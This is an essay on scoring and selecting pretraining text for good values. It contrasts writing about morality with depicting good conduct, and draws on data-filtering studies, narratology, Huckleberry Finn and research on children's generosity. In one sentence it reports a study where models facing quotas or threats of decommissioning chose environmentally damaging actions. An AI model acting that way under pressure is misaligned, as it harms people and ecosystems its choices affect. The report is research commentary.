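# Writing about morality versus showing good values in text selected for pretraining

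## How web text is scored and selected before pretraining

A large language model learns most of what it knows by predicting text, and its developers choose that text. They usually start with more web pages than they want to use, so they score the pages and use the scores to decide which ones to train on and how often. Most scores so far measure quality or harm. A developer could also score pages for the values in them, in the hope that a model trained on better examples will behave better. A page could score well because it is about morality or because the people in it act well. Two invented passages show the difference.

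> Honesty is the foundation of a good life. A person of integrity tells the truth even when it costs her something, because she knows that every lie, however small, is a wrong done to someone else. Let each of us ask whether we have lived up to that duty.

> Before she locked up, Marta went through the school's invoice again. It charged for forty boxes, but only thirty-six had been sent. She typed out a new one for thirty-six, clipped the refund and a note to it, and caught the last post.

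Suppose a developer wants an honest model and has room for only one of these passages. The sermon uses the words honesty, integrity, wrong and duty. Marta's story uses none of them, but it shows what an honest clerk does about a mistake that put money in her employer's till and that the school might never have noticed. Which passage a filter should keep depends partly on how developers score text and partly on what models learn from it.

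### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it better predicts each next token in a very large body of text. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. The procedure doesn't mark some documents as admirable and others as warnings, so the model learns to continue sermons, invoices and threats alike. Developers therefore influence the model at this stage mainly by choosing how much of each kind of text to include.

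Midtraining is a late stage of pretraining that uses a smaller, chosen set of documents. Post-training then turns the model into a chat assistant. It usually begins with supervised finetuning, in which the model imitates example conversations. Later stages may include preference training, which pushes the model towards the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and midtrained them on 50 billion. They then used about 4 billion tokens for supervised finetuning and finished post-training with 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

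The boundary between the first two stages is loose. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) uses "midtraining" for the final "cooldown" part of pretraining. Timing still matters here because most experiments on teaching values add their documents late, while a filter on web text affects training from the first token.

Developers hope to change a model's disposition, its tendency to act in a certain way across situations, which can differ from what the model says about itself. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Teach reality, not ethics*, describe a test from their companion paper in which about twenty models scored high on stated concern for ecosystems. When the scenario added a quota, a single metric to maximise or a threat of decommissioning, the same models chose badly in most of the cases where the damage was irreversible.

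### From a rubric to a training set

A web-scale corpus is too large for people to read, and running a large language model over all of it is expensive. Developers therefore write a rubric, the instructions for scoring a document, and have a large language model (the LLM judge) apply it to a sample. They train a small model to reproduce the judge's scores, then run the small model over the whole corpus. They keep every document that scores above a cut-off, or draw documents at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen.

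*QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) is old by the standards of the field and used very small models, but it is a good precedent to examine because each step was published. It rated text on four criteria: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. The judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, saw two texts at a time and chose the one with more of the quality in question. In a small trial, the researchers ranked ten documents for writing style themselves. The judge's pairwise choices reproduced their order with a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would be a perfect match), against 0.61 when it graded each text from 1 to 10.

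They also checked the judge against their own preferences on 1,600 pairs per criterion. It agreed more than 97% of the time on three criteria and 92% of the time on facts and trivia. They had picked texts with clear differences, so these figures are little evidence of how well the judge handles the middle of the range, where many texts fall.

For each criterion the judge then compared 250,000 pairs, seeing every pair in both orders to cancel any preference for whichever text came first. To turn choices into ratings, Wettig and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical method for ranking things by contests between pairs. It gives each text a rating *s* such that

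P(judge prefers B to A) = σ(s_B − s_A),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Equal ratings mean even odds, and a gap of 1 means that the judge picks the higher-rated text about 73% of the time. They finetuned a model of 1.3 billion parameters to predict these ratings from the text alone, and it matched over 93% of the judge's choices on pairs it had not seen. Running it over a corpus of 260 billion tokens took the equivalent of 520 hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip.

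From those 260 billion tokens they selected 30 billion, with this sampling rule:

P(document i) ∝ exp(s_i / τ).

The temperature τ sets how strongly the ratings affect which documents are drawn. Wettig and colleagues rescaled the ratings to a standard deviation of 1. If two documents' ratings are two standard deviations apart, the higher-rated one is about 2.7 times as likely to come up in a given draw at τ = 2, and about 7.4 times as likely at τ = 1. As τ approaches 0, the rule takes only the top-rated documents ("top-k" selection), and as τ grows without limit, it becomes a plain random draw.

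They trained a new 1.3-billion-parameter model on each selection. Some of the results follow. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text it has not seen, so lower is better. The other columns are average scores on test tasks, where higher is better.

| Selection of 30 billion tokens | Perplexity | Reading | Common sense | World knowledge | All ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
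| Random | 8.96 | 50.9 | 55.0 | 14.9 | 44.9 |
| Educational value, top-rated only | 10.59 | 54.7 | 54.9 | 14.4 | 46.7 |
| Educational value, sampled at τ = 2 | 8.91 | 53.3 | 56.3 | 15.7 | 46.7 |
| Required expertise, top-rated only | 11.54 | 52.8 | 48.7 | 14.3 | 43.9 |
| Required expertise, sampled at τ = 2 | 8.93 | 52.7 | 55.5 | 15.0 | 46.0 |

Taking only the top-rated documents made perplexity much worse on every criterion. Wettig and colleagues think these documents do not cover the range of text well enough. Task results were more mixed. For educational value, the top-rated selection had the same average as sampling, but it gained on reading and lost on world knowledge, whereas sampling beat the random draw on all ten tasks. For required expertise, the top-rated selection scored below the random draw. The case for sampling is therefore that it does less harm on other measures, but the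 evidence comes from small models and tests of capability, and the experiment did not measure conduct.

Wettig and colleagues observed that some pages rated highly for educational value were about education, such as pages on schools and universities, but were not themselves educational. They suggest that a better prompt or a stronger judge might fix this. Similarly, a judge asked for honest conduct might well return pages about honesty.

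Sampling also changes the mix of topics. Drawing one page in ten from a collection of web pages with known subjects, by educational value at τ = 2, kept 16% of the pages on research and universities and 6% of those on women's fashion.

In *propella-1* (2026), Idahl, Droste and colleagues describe the pipeline behind FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 web dataset, as the dominant approach since then. In that pipeline, a large model scores a sample of documents for educational value, a small classifier learns to predict the scores, and documents below a cut-off are removed. They object that a single number mixes up several qualities, and they note that FineWeb-Edu's filter favoured history and science over entertainment and travel. Their own small models label each document on 18 properties. In one run, 3,936 graphics processors labelled about 500 million documents in roughly three and a half hours, so the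 computing required no longer seems a serious reason not to score the web for values. Other researchers have moved away from general notions of quality. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a page's score estimates how much it helps a model on chosen benchmarks.

### Filtering, selecting and adding

Developers can use scores, or do without them, to change the training data in three ways that are easy to run together.

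Filtering removes documents. Minder and colleagues used a harm classifier from earlier work on safety pretraining to grade about 500 million documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). They counted documents graded 3 or above as harmful, which made up 5.5% of the tokens, and trained one comparison model without learning from them. Filters can also work without a model. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist to remove talk about AI systems, which flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data, and replaced what they removed by sampling again from the rest. If a filter removes only a small part of the data, the rest of the mixture stays much the same.

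Selecting or upweighting documents, as QuRating does, changes the proportions of existing text but cannot supply what is missing from the web. It also changes the mix of other traits, such as subject, style and type of site. Selecting for Marta's kind of honesty might therefore also mean selecting for short stories about shops, or for fiction in general.

Adding means putting new documents into the training data, mostly synthetic ones written by a language model. Tice and colleagues generated stories, articles and lecture transcripts in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. When documents in which the AI chooses well made up about 1% of the training tokens, misaligned answers on their tests fell far more than they did with filtering. Northen and Wang had one model rewrite scientific papers on how people and ecosystems depend on each other, and a separate model check the cases for relevance.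 They turned 934 of the 2,653 cases that passed into training documents. This also counts as adding because the documents are new, although their facts come from real research. Minder and colleagues also added text with the method that gives *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* its name, inserting short first-person moral reflections into about a tenth of the pretraining documents.

Experiments that add synthetic documents are weak evidence about the effects of selecting existing ones. Someone who commissions synthetic documents decides what happens in them, who acts and whether the text explains the reasons, and can produce thousands of variations on one situation. A developer who selects web text gets only the documents that a score picks out. A model that learns honesty from ten thousand purpose-written stories about honest clerks may still learn little from web pages that a judge has rated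 as honest, depending on which pages those are.

### Quality, harm and good values

Published pipelines score web text almost entirely for quality and harm. Idahl and colleagues score 18 properties, including writing quality, information density, educational value and reasoning depth. The only one close to morals is content safety, which grades inappropriate or harmful material. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) includes a scoring prompt that comes closer to morals, because it asks a model to rate web documents for harmful or coercive content separately from their quality. But its purpose was to build finetuning sets for studying how models go wrong, and a low score means only that the page lacks something bad. Neither Marta's story nor the sermon contains anything harmful or coercive, so both would score low.

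The same holds for *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, a forum post written as a course project. It proposes having a language model rate each piece of pretraining text against principles that the developer chooses. The developer then discards the worst pieces and has a model rewrite the doubtful ones. In theory the developer could choose any quality, but the worked example is deception, and the author trained no model to test the idea.

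As of early October 2026, there seems to be no published pipeline that scores web text for good values, selects text by that score and trains a model on the result, though companies may have unpublished work. The closest is a recipe in an appendix to *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper represents a person's or model's values as a point in a space of ten dimensions from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including benevolence, conformity, power and hedonism. To move a model towards a target point, a developer would place each candidate document in the same space, keep those within a set distance of the target, keep fewer of those that pull the other way, and continue pretraining on the remaining text. Zhang and colleagues reserve this method for values that prompts, guided reasoning and finetuning have all failed to shift, and the appendix includes no results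 from a model trained this way.

The recipe would work for any target, even a profile high in power, so the developer decides what counts as "good" by choosing the target. It also doesn't separate writing about morality from showing good values. A page might land close to benevolence because its author recommends kindness or because somebody in it is kind, and the distance to the target would be the same.

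## Discussing ethics, preaching and acting well in text

A page that rates high for kindness may contain an argument about kindness, an appeal for more of it, a report that somebody praised it, a story in which somebody is kind, or a kind reply to a stranger's question. A developer may not want all of these equally. Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. In a passage that *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes, the company is "less interested in Claude's ethical theorizing" than in Claude's knowing how to be ethical in a specific context. A developer with that aim has to distinguish these kinds of pages when choosing training text.

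### Five things a writer can do

A writer who analyses ethics works through a moral question, such as whether letting someone go on believing a falsehood is as bad as lying to them. The writer may take a side, but gives the reader arguments to weigh rather than instructions.

*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025), a study of German parliamentary debates, newspapers and other public texts, counts a passage as moralizing if it contains a moral value, a demand, and an argument that links the two. "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals" has all three. The demand can also be implicit, as it was in nearly half of the cases (47%). For example, someone who observes that women still earn less than men, although the German constitution guarantees equality, is implicitly asking for equal pay. Sermons are the clearest case of moralizing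 text, but much political text also fits the definition.

A writer can report a moral judgment without making one or asking anything of the reader, as in "The ombudsman called the delay a breach of duty." Each of the 11,503 passages that Becker and colleagues gathered contained at least one of 3,000 words that hint at morality, yet neutral uses like this outnumbered moralizations. The line between the two isn't sharp. Two annotators who sorted the passages independently agreed well beyond chance (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). But when five people sorted the same 150 passages with the same instructions, the students found moralizing in under a quarter of them and the more experienced researchers in 38%.

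Depicting conduct means showing what an agent notices, decides and does in a particular case, as in the story of Marta and her invoice. The writer may praise the agent, condemn her or make no comment.

Writers can act on a value in the writing itself. Someone on a home-repair forum adds to an old thread: "I told you 10 mm further up. It's 8, and a 10 will crack the housing, so I've corrected the first post too in case anyone reads only that." A scientist retracts her own paper and explains which measurement failed. A reviewer states an opponent's argument in terms the opponent would accept before criticizing it. None of them needs to mention honesty or fairness, and their subject may have nothing to do with ethics. A writer can also be contemptuous throughout an essay on the importance of compassion.

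Moral discourse consists of analysis, exhortation and reports of moral judgments. Exhibited values are those a reader can infer from depicted or enacted conduct, meaning what a character or author notices, decides and does. Researchers who test AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, draw a similar distinction. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) scores an agent's values from the whole record of what it did, and treats values as motivational preferences that hold across situations, "rather than moral labels". Most documents mix several of these five kinds of writing, so a rater usually has to judge how much of each a page contains.

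### Moral words and good conduct

Two questions sort most short passages. Does the passage contain moral vocabulary, and does it show good conduct?

A word counts as moral vocabulary if it names a moral concept in context. "Right" counts in "the right thing to do" but not in "turn right". Philosophers distinguish thin moral words such as "right", "wrong" and "ought", which only evaluate, from thick ones such as "kind", "courageous" and "cruel", which also describe. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) uses this distinction in its guide for annotators, and the table below counts both. The table leaves out "hurt" and "harmful". Trager and colleagues take them as signs of a moral concern with care, but they also have non-moral uses, as in "my knee hurts".

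A text shows good conduct if a reader could remove every word of praise or blame and still point to something that a character or the writer noticed, decided or did well. "Dan was a kind and decent man" fails this test because it doesn't describe anything Dan noticed, decided or did. A word list is nearly enough to identify moral vocabulary, but judging conduct requires a rater with views on what good conduct is.

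| | Moral vocabulary | No moral vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Good conduct shown | Passage 1. It would be wrong to leave him at the bus stop, Dan thought, and it was his duty to help. He moved the tools off the passenger seat and drove the old man home to Fenwick. | Passage 2. Dan pulled up at the bus stop and wound the window down. He moved the tools off the passenger seat and drove the old man home to Fenwick. |
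| No good conduct shown | Passage 3. To pass by a stranger in need is a moral failure, and each of us has a duty to stop. Ask yourself tonight whether you have lived with compassion. | Passage 4. The last bus to Fenwick leaves the library at 9.40 on weekdays. On Sundays the service ends at six. |

Passages 1 and 2 end with the same sentence. If the rater strikes "wrong" and "duty" from Passage 1, Dan still gives the old man a lift. If she strikes the moral words from Passage 3, no one in it does anything. Passage 4 is a plain timetable. If the writer added "Check the board on bank holidays, because the website is often out of date", she would show some thought for the person waiting in the cold, and the passage would belong with Passage 2.

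Everyday speech belongs mostly in the right-hand column. For *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) used a phone app to record short snippets from the days of 542 people in the United States. Trained annotators labelled 50,961 transcripts and found moral content in 4.7% of them, even though they counted remarks such as "I love you too sweet pea" as examples of care. The share in Facebook posts was 2.2%. Other people estimated that about a fifth of their conversations touched on morality.

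These figures count only moral talk. An earlier study that Atari and colleagues cite counted moral events instead. Its researchers asked people repeatedly over several days whether they had done, undergone, seen or heard of something moral or immoral, and people said yes 28.9% of the time. Atari and colleagues suspect that this method inflates the number. But if the true rate is even half that, many moral events happen without moral talk, and a filter that looks for moral words will miss them.

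### Moral reasons in everyday words

Passage 2 leaves Dan's motive blank. The old man might be his father, or a paying fare. One line of speech narrows it down.

> Passage 5. "The last bus has gone, and he'll be stuck there all night if I leave," Dan said into the phone. He moved the tools off the passenger seat and drove the old man home to Fenwick.

In Passage 5, Dan gives a moral reason without using a moral word or stating a verdict. A moral reason is a fact about what an action would do to somebody, or about what somebody has a claim to, that an agent counts for or against the action. Moral vocabulary often gives only the verdict. From "wrong" and "duty" in Passage 1, the reader learns what Dan concluded about leaving, but not which facts about the old man's situation led him to that conclusion.

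If another bus were due in ten minutes, the reason in Passage 5 would no longer apply, and a reader could guess that Dan would wave and drive on. Passage 1 doesn't help a reader predict what he would do, because "it was his duty to help" could be said whenever the next bus was due.

The words alone don't make the reason moral. A burglar who has locked a night watchman in a storeroom might also say "he'll be stuck there all night if I leave", and then happily leave. He has noticed the same sort of fact but counts it in favour of leaving. Dan shows his concern through both the fact he mentions and what he does about it, so a rater who looks only at the remark, or only at the lift, will miss part of it. Some everyday reasons aren't moral at all. "I'll get a ticket if I park here" has much the same grammar, but only the speaker's money is at stake.

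The concern in Passage 5 is Dan's, and the narrator only records it. If a third sentence had Dan ask for forty pounds at the door, we would read the passage differently.

People can usually recognise a moral issue when it is described without moral words. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, wrote pairs of short phrases with a better and a worse version, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. None of the phrases contained a word that the study counted as a verdict. Five annotators, who did not know what the researchers expected, said which version was better and what kind of standard was at stake. Of the 89 pairs written as moral, 80 passed a test that required at least four annotators to see a moral standard in them. Most pairs about manners, prudence, taste or evidence were not judged to be moral, so the annotators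 weren't calling everything moral.

Language models, too, can respond to moral vocabulary separately from moral content. Liga and colleagues gave the phrases to 14 models, with and without the word "morally" after them. In seven of the models, they also studied features, which are patterns of internal activity identified by a separately trained network, focusing on those that had distinguished moral from neutral prompts in an earlier search. Most of these features responded much more to the word "morally" than to what the phrase described. The components that shaped the models' verdicts did so with or without the word, and played the same role for a rude remark as for a theft. A feature that seems to represent morality may therefore be detecting moral vocabulary instead.

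The same gap exists in how people write. In one example from the guide by Trager and colleagues, a sports fan expresses loyalty without using the word when he declares that it's his team forever, whatever the score. The guide also cites a study that compared people's Facebook posts with their answers to a questionnaire about their moral concerns. People who were more concerned with care, fairness or purity used more of the matching words, but the researchers found no such link for loyalty and authority.

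Some researchers already score moral reasoning with this in mind. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) uses a prompt for writing scoring criteria meant to reward an answer for identifying and weighing the relevant considerations "without naming or relying on explicit moral theories". The criteria exclude those theories but would still allow moral words. Philosophers disagree about whether Dan acts better when moved by the old man's plight or by the thought of duty, but the distinction between reasons and vocabulary doesn't depend on who is right.

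### Character, narrator and author

> Passage 6. "History will judge us by our compassion for the weak," Councillor Hale told the meeting, to applause. Driving home, he saw an old man at the bus stop, remembered that the last bus had gone, and turned up the radio.

Hale is a hypocrite. He speaks eloquently about compassion but doesn't stop the car. By the two questions in the table, Passage 6 belongs in the same cell as the sermon in Passage 3, since it has moral vocabulary and no good conduct. But readers would take the two differently, because Passage 6 conveys the author's values as well as Hale's. The narrator doesn't judge Hale, but the author does by putting the speech and the radio side by side. If the next sentence had Hale turning back at the roundabout or racing to a hospital, the reader would reconsider both him and the author's intent.

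The entry *Narrator* in the living handbook of narratology treats the narrator as a strictly textual category, the position inside the text from which the telling comes, and distinguishes it from the author. The difference is easy to see when a narrator misjudges what he tells. Shen's entry in the same handbook, *Unreliability*, discusses Ambrose Bierce's story "Oil of Dog", whose narrator recalls how as a boy he helped his "honest" mother throw babies into a river that nature "had thoughtfully provided for the purpose". He may report the facts correctly, but his evaluation of them is monstrous, and the reader understands that Bierce does not share it. The critic Wayne Booth called narrators unreliable when they do not speak or act in accordance with the norms of the work.

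The author of a story has no separate voice in which to correct the narrator. Yacobi points out in *Narrative and Normative Pattern* that the author's norms reach the reader only through a narrator the reader can't simply trust. Booth's solution to this problem was the "implied author", the version of the author that a reader builds from the whole work.

The implied author can differ from the living person. According to Schmid's handbook entry *Implied Author* (2013), the late Tolstoy was much less convinced of many of his ideas than his books suggest, and Dostoevsky's late novels show a remarkable understanding of ideologies that he attacked fiercely as a journalist. The entry also records the objection that Booth and the critics who took up his concept have not shown how to identify the implied author of a given text, which matters to anyone who wants to score documents.

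A developer selecting training text can mostly ignore the actual author, since the model trains on the words. For a rater, the author's values are therefore the ones the whole document supports, though two careful raters may still disagree about what those are. Such disagreement is less of a problem in a forum answer or a memo, where the narrator is normally the author.

### Harder documents

In Aesop's "The Ant and the Grasshopper", a hardworking ant refuses to share his food with the grasshopper. Wu and Piper (2026) note in *Lessons Without Borders?* that one reader may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those with resources should share. If the fable ends with "hard work pays off", the reader knows what the narrator values, and presumably what the author does, and the story becomes an exhortation. But the ant still both works hard and refuses to share, and if the fable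 ended with the other moral, he would be the bad example.

Readers draw different morals from a story that doesn't state one. Wu and Piper asked people in 14 language communities to write morals for summaries of 14 novels, then scored how similar the morals were in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. Pairs of morals written in different languages scored 0.42 on average. Pairs in the same language scored only about 0.01 higher, so most of the disagreement was not between cultures.

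Unlike Councillor Hale, a villain who preaches may mean every word. An inquisitor who burns heretics out of duty to their souls speaks and acts from the same sincerely held values, which are moral values even though their effects are terrible. This happens outside fiction too. One of the moralizations that Becker and colleagues collected is a complaint that immigrants take jobs from hardworking citizens and undermine "our values". Readers have to judge what the inquisitor's author thinks from the rest of the book, including who suffers and whose account of it they come to believe. If the narrator admires the inquisitor throughout and nothing in the story counts against him, the reader has good reason to think the author shares his values.

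An ethics textbook uses a lot of moral vocabulary but usually doesn't show anyone acting. Its author explains why a utilitarian would sacrifice one person to save five and why a Kantian would refuse, and a rater should not attribute either view to her. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) applies a similar rule to an AI participant in a discussion forum. The judge needs evidence that the participant endorses a choice, "not merely that it discusses or criticizes it". A reader can still infer how the textbook's author treats people she disagrees with, and would judge her differently if she summarised the Kantian position with a sneer. If she closed the chapter with an appeal to give up meat, she would be exhorting as well as analysing.

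A news report of a fraud shows bad conduct and often some good conduct too, such as that of an accountant who noticed that two suppliers shared a bank account and kept asking about it. Those values belong to the thief and the accountant, and if the report quotes the judge on "a shameful abuse of trust", that view is the judge's. The reporter's own values show in whether she prints the accused man's denial and makes clear what the court has yet to decide. If an editor cuts the accountant to save space, the report still contains moral language but loses its best example of good conduct.

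In satire, a text's apparent values can be the opposite of its author's. Suppose a page reads, "Our company takes its duty to the river seriously, which is why we have moved the fish." On a humour site, the narrator is a shameless spokesman and the author probably cares about rivers. In a real press release, the same words would show an author dodging the question. The reader has to know where the sentence appeared to tell which it is, and a rater who sees only a short extract may not. Becker and colleagues list irony and missing context among the things that caused errors when language models searched for moralizing.

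A safety engineer's incident report may contain no moral word from start to finish:

> The relief valve opened forty seconds late because I had copied the setting from an old drawing. Two fitters were inside the fence at the time. We have since checked the other eleven valves and found one more with the same fault.

The engineer is author, narrator and character at once. She admits a mistake, mentions the people it put at risk and looks for further mistakes, so a reader can infer that she is honest, concerned for others and thorough. The fitters inside the fence are a moral reason of the same kind as Dan's old man. If she had blamed a contractor without checking, the reader would judge her differently. The reader could not have known if she had left out the second faulty valve. If the company's form has boxes for the cause, the people exposed and other equipment checked, she chose less of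 what to write, and part of the credit goes to whoever designed the form.

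## Whether acting well requires moral vocabulary

The engineer who reported her own mistake with the relief valve used no moral words, and adding some would probably not have made her more honest. If people can act well without moral vocabulary, a developer who wants a well-behaved model might do better to train it on text about people like her than on essays about honesty. This argument has three premises.

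1. A good agent responds to the features of a situation that make an act right, such as the two fitters inside the fence, and not to the word "right".
2. An agent can respond to those features without applying moral concepts to them.
3. Text that shows somebody responding to them teaches this better than text that names the virtue.

Philosophers have argued for decades over whether good people need the idea of rightness. Even if good people don't need it, moral language might still be necessary for teaching people to be good, which is an empirical question. A woman might learn kindness from sermons, for example, and then practise it without thinking about duty.

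### Huckleberry Finn and his conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck, a white boy of 13 or 14, drifts down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. As they near free territory, Huck's conscience torments him because he believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in and meets two slave hunters, who ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says "He's white." Afterwards he is sure he has done wrong.

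In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) points out that every reason Huck can state is a reason for giving Jim up. Huck thinks about Miss Watson, about what he knew and could have done, and about a stranger who owns Jim's children. Only his feelings favor protecting Jim. When Jim calls him the only friend he has, Huck paddles more slowly, and when Jim praises him for keeping his promise, he feels sick. Bennett concludes that sympathy, by which he means any kind of fellow-feeling, defeated a bad morality. A rater who used Huck's talk of right and wrong to judge the values in the chapter would get those values backwards.

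Bennett's reading supports only part of the argument, though. Huck does the right thing while judging it wrong, so he can act rightly without a correct moral judgment. But if he feels only a pull to protect Jim and has no reasons for doing so, he isn't clearly responding to what makes the act right. Nomy Arpaly's account explains how he could be. In a passage that Clarke (2020) quotes in *Huckleberry Finn’s Conscience*, she writes that Huck "constantly perceives data (never deliberated upon)" which amount to the message that Jim is a person like himself. On her view, Huck deserves praise because Jim's personhood moves him, even though he hasn't consciously noticed that it does.

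Clarke objects that both philosophers neglect the last part of the book. Jim is a prisoner in a cabin on a plantation, and Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free him. Tom wants an escape like those in adventure novels, so they drag it out for three weeks. They hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, which damages his teeth, and fill the cabin with spiders, snakes and rats. Huck raises some practical objections but goes along, and he is pleased with how well the candlestick worked. Clarke doubts that Huck ever saw Jim as a person. Even on the raft, he notes, Huck feels for the stranger who might lose Jim's children but not for the children or their mother. Huck's sympathies were shaped by a slave-owning society, so they are a poor check on its principles.

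Arpaly wrote in 2015 that her argument didn't depend on whether she had understood Twain correctly. That seems fair if the question is whether someone could be like Huck as she describes him. Clarke's objection still matters to a developer, who wants a disposition that lasts from one situation to the next. Huck's good response in one chapter doesn't protect Jim later. After lying to the slave hunters, Huck decides to stop bothering about right and wrong and do whatever comes handiest. Clarke concludes that people need conscious moral deliberation to overcome bad assumptions.

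### Caring about the person and caring about what is right

In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), Bernard Williams discusses a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man is moved by the thought that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, Williams says he has had "one thought too many", because his wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough.

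The example is compatible with moral thinking in the background. A good husband would presumably not push a stranger under the water to reach his wife sooner, and he can respect that limit without thinking about it as he dives.

Michael Smith makes a related charge in *The Moral Problem* (1994). When somebody convinces a good person that she has been wrong about a moral question, her motives usually change to match. One explanation is that she already wanted to do whatever is right, and has just learned what that is. Smith objects that good people care directly about honesty, justice and how their friends and children fare, and that somebody who cares about these things only because they are right has made a fetish of morality.

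Paulina Sliwa and Zoë Johnson King defend the motive that Smith distrusts. In "Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge" (2016), Sliwa argues that a person earns moral credit for a right act when she knows that it is right and does it out of concern for doing right. In "Accidentally Doing the Right Thing" (2020), Johnson King argues that people who respond to the features that make an act right, without any idea that it is right, do the right thing by accident. An older example from Barbara Herman illustrates the worry. Late one night, someone sees a stranger struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum and helps out of sympathy, but the stranger is stealing a painting. The stranger did need help, but sympathy gave the helper no reason to ask what else was going on.

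Smith's charge seems strong only against a person who cares about nothing except doing right. Most people who want to do right also love their children, and the wish to do right helps them when they suspect they have missed something. It would help a model that acts for strangers in unfamiliar situations in the same way.

None of this requires moral words. Sliwa and Johnson King are concerned with what an agent knows and intends, and the engineer may have known that she ought to own up. If they are right, a developer should value documents in which people stop to check whether they are making a mistake, with or without the word "ought".

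### What explicit principles add

Bennett himself thinks that people should have principles. When a person is too angry, depressed or self-absorbed to feel sympathy, principles can guide her until the feeling returns. Sympathy can also lead people to do the wrong thing. In his example, a sick child clings to his mother and screams when the doctor comes near. If she acts on her sympathy for his fear, the doctor won't get to examine him.

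Principles also need checking, and Bennett recommends testing them against one's sympathies. His example is the poet Wilfred Owen, who went into the First World War an enthusiastic soldier and came to reject the old line that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Bennett also discusses two men who used moral language to defend cruelty. Heinrich Himmler told SS generals that they had remained decent while carrying out mass murder. Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American preacher, taught that sinners deserve to burn for ever and that the saints in heaven will rejoice to see it. Bennett considers Edwards's morality worse than Himmler's, yet a judge that rewards moral seriousness could easily score Edwards's sermons highly.

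Edwards argues that any crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad and so merits infinite punishment. Because he states his reasoning, a reader who disagrees can say which step fails. A reader can't do this with the sick feeling Huck Finn has in the canoe, because Huck gives no reasoning for it.

Bennett writes that Huck never thinks to himself that nobody can own a person and that he therefore isn't a thief. That principle would have applied to Jim's children, whom Huck had never met, and it might have reminded him in the cabin that Jim was not a toy. Clarke's reading of an earlier chapter also suggests what a principle could have done. Huck easily keeps a promise not to report Jim when he has just heard that Miss Watson plans to sell Jim down the river, away from his family. Clarke thinks Huck's conscience doesn't trouble him then because he has those facts in mind, and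 troubles him later when he doesn't.

Huck's missing principle would be hard to state without words such as "own" and "steal", used in a moral sense. Plenty of general guidance can be stated without such words, for example "if you find one valve set wrong, check the others". So the case for explicit principles is stronger than the case for moral vocabulary, but the vocabulary seems necessary for some of the principles that matter most, including those used to judge that a whole society is wrong.

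### Preaching and example in the laboratory

In the 1960s, psychologists began to compare what children learn from adults' words with what they learn from adults' actions. In Bryan's *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (1968), 91 children won gift certificates in a bowling game, and each watched an adult either give some certificates to the needy or refuse. The adult also urged charity, preached greed or made neutral conversation. The children could then donate while alone. More of them gave if the adult had given, whatever the adult had said. The amount donated didn't differ significantly between the groups.

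Steinberg and Wilhelm (2003), in *Giving*, review the experiments that followed and place the effect of example among the most robust findings in the field. They describe the results for preaching about norms as less uniform, citing Bryan and Walbek (1970) and Rushton (1975). Ottoni-Wilhelm, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Raising Charitable Children*, also call the results for example robust and those for talk somewhat more mixed. They list Bryan and Walbek's experiment as a success for example but an exception for talk, and one by Lipscomb, Bregman and McAllister (1983) as an exception for both.

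An adult's example can also fail when giving requires a sacrifice from the child. In *The Elicitation and Durability of Altruistic Behavior in Children*, White (1967) compared children who only watched an adult give with children who also rehearsed giving themselves, and measured their private donations immediately and several days later. When the stakes were reasonably high, watching alone was not enough to get children to give. Teaching may matter more for other kinds of norm. In *Preaching and Practicing*, Rosenhan, Frederick and Burrowes (1967) varied both what an adult taught children about when to reward themselves and what the adult did. The children who kept most closely to a strict standard were among those the adult had taught to follow it.

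The content of the preaching also matters. In most experiments, though not all, children gave more when an adult explained how the other person felt and how the help would benefit them. Steinberg and Wilhelm give the example of a parent who says she feels bad for people without a home and wants to make their lives a little easier. She gives a moral reason in everyday words, as Dan did at the bus stop. Eisenberg and Geisheker tested this kind of appeal against appeals to norms and neutral talk in *Content of preachings and power of the model/preacher*. In their first two studies, with 278 third and fourth graders, appeals to empathy raised generosity whether or not the speaker was an adult with power over the child, such as the school's principal.

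Naming a value seems to work better when an adult attaches it to something the child has already done. Steinberg and Wilhelm cite several studies in which adults told children who had helped that they were helpful people. The effects lasted and spread to other kinds of helping. These results count against removing value words from moral education altogether, but they don't support sermons, which usually aren't a response to anything the listeners have done.

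### Preaching and example at home

Most of these experiments used adults the children didn't live with. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues used nationally representative surveys to look for the same effects in American families. They compared each child at different ages, and siblings with each other, to see whether children were more likely to give to charity when their parents gave or talked to them about giving.

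Such comparisons can mislead, because parents react to how their children are turning out. For the comparison of a child with herself, the estimate *b* tends towards

b = β + π₁V / ((π₁² + π₂²)V + U),

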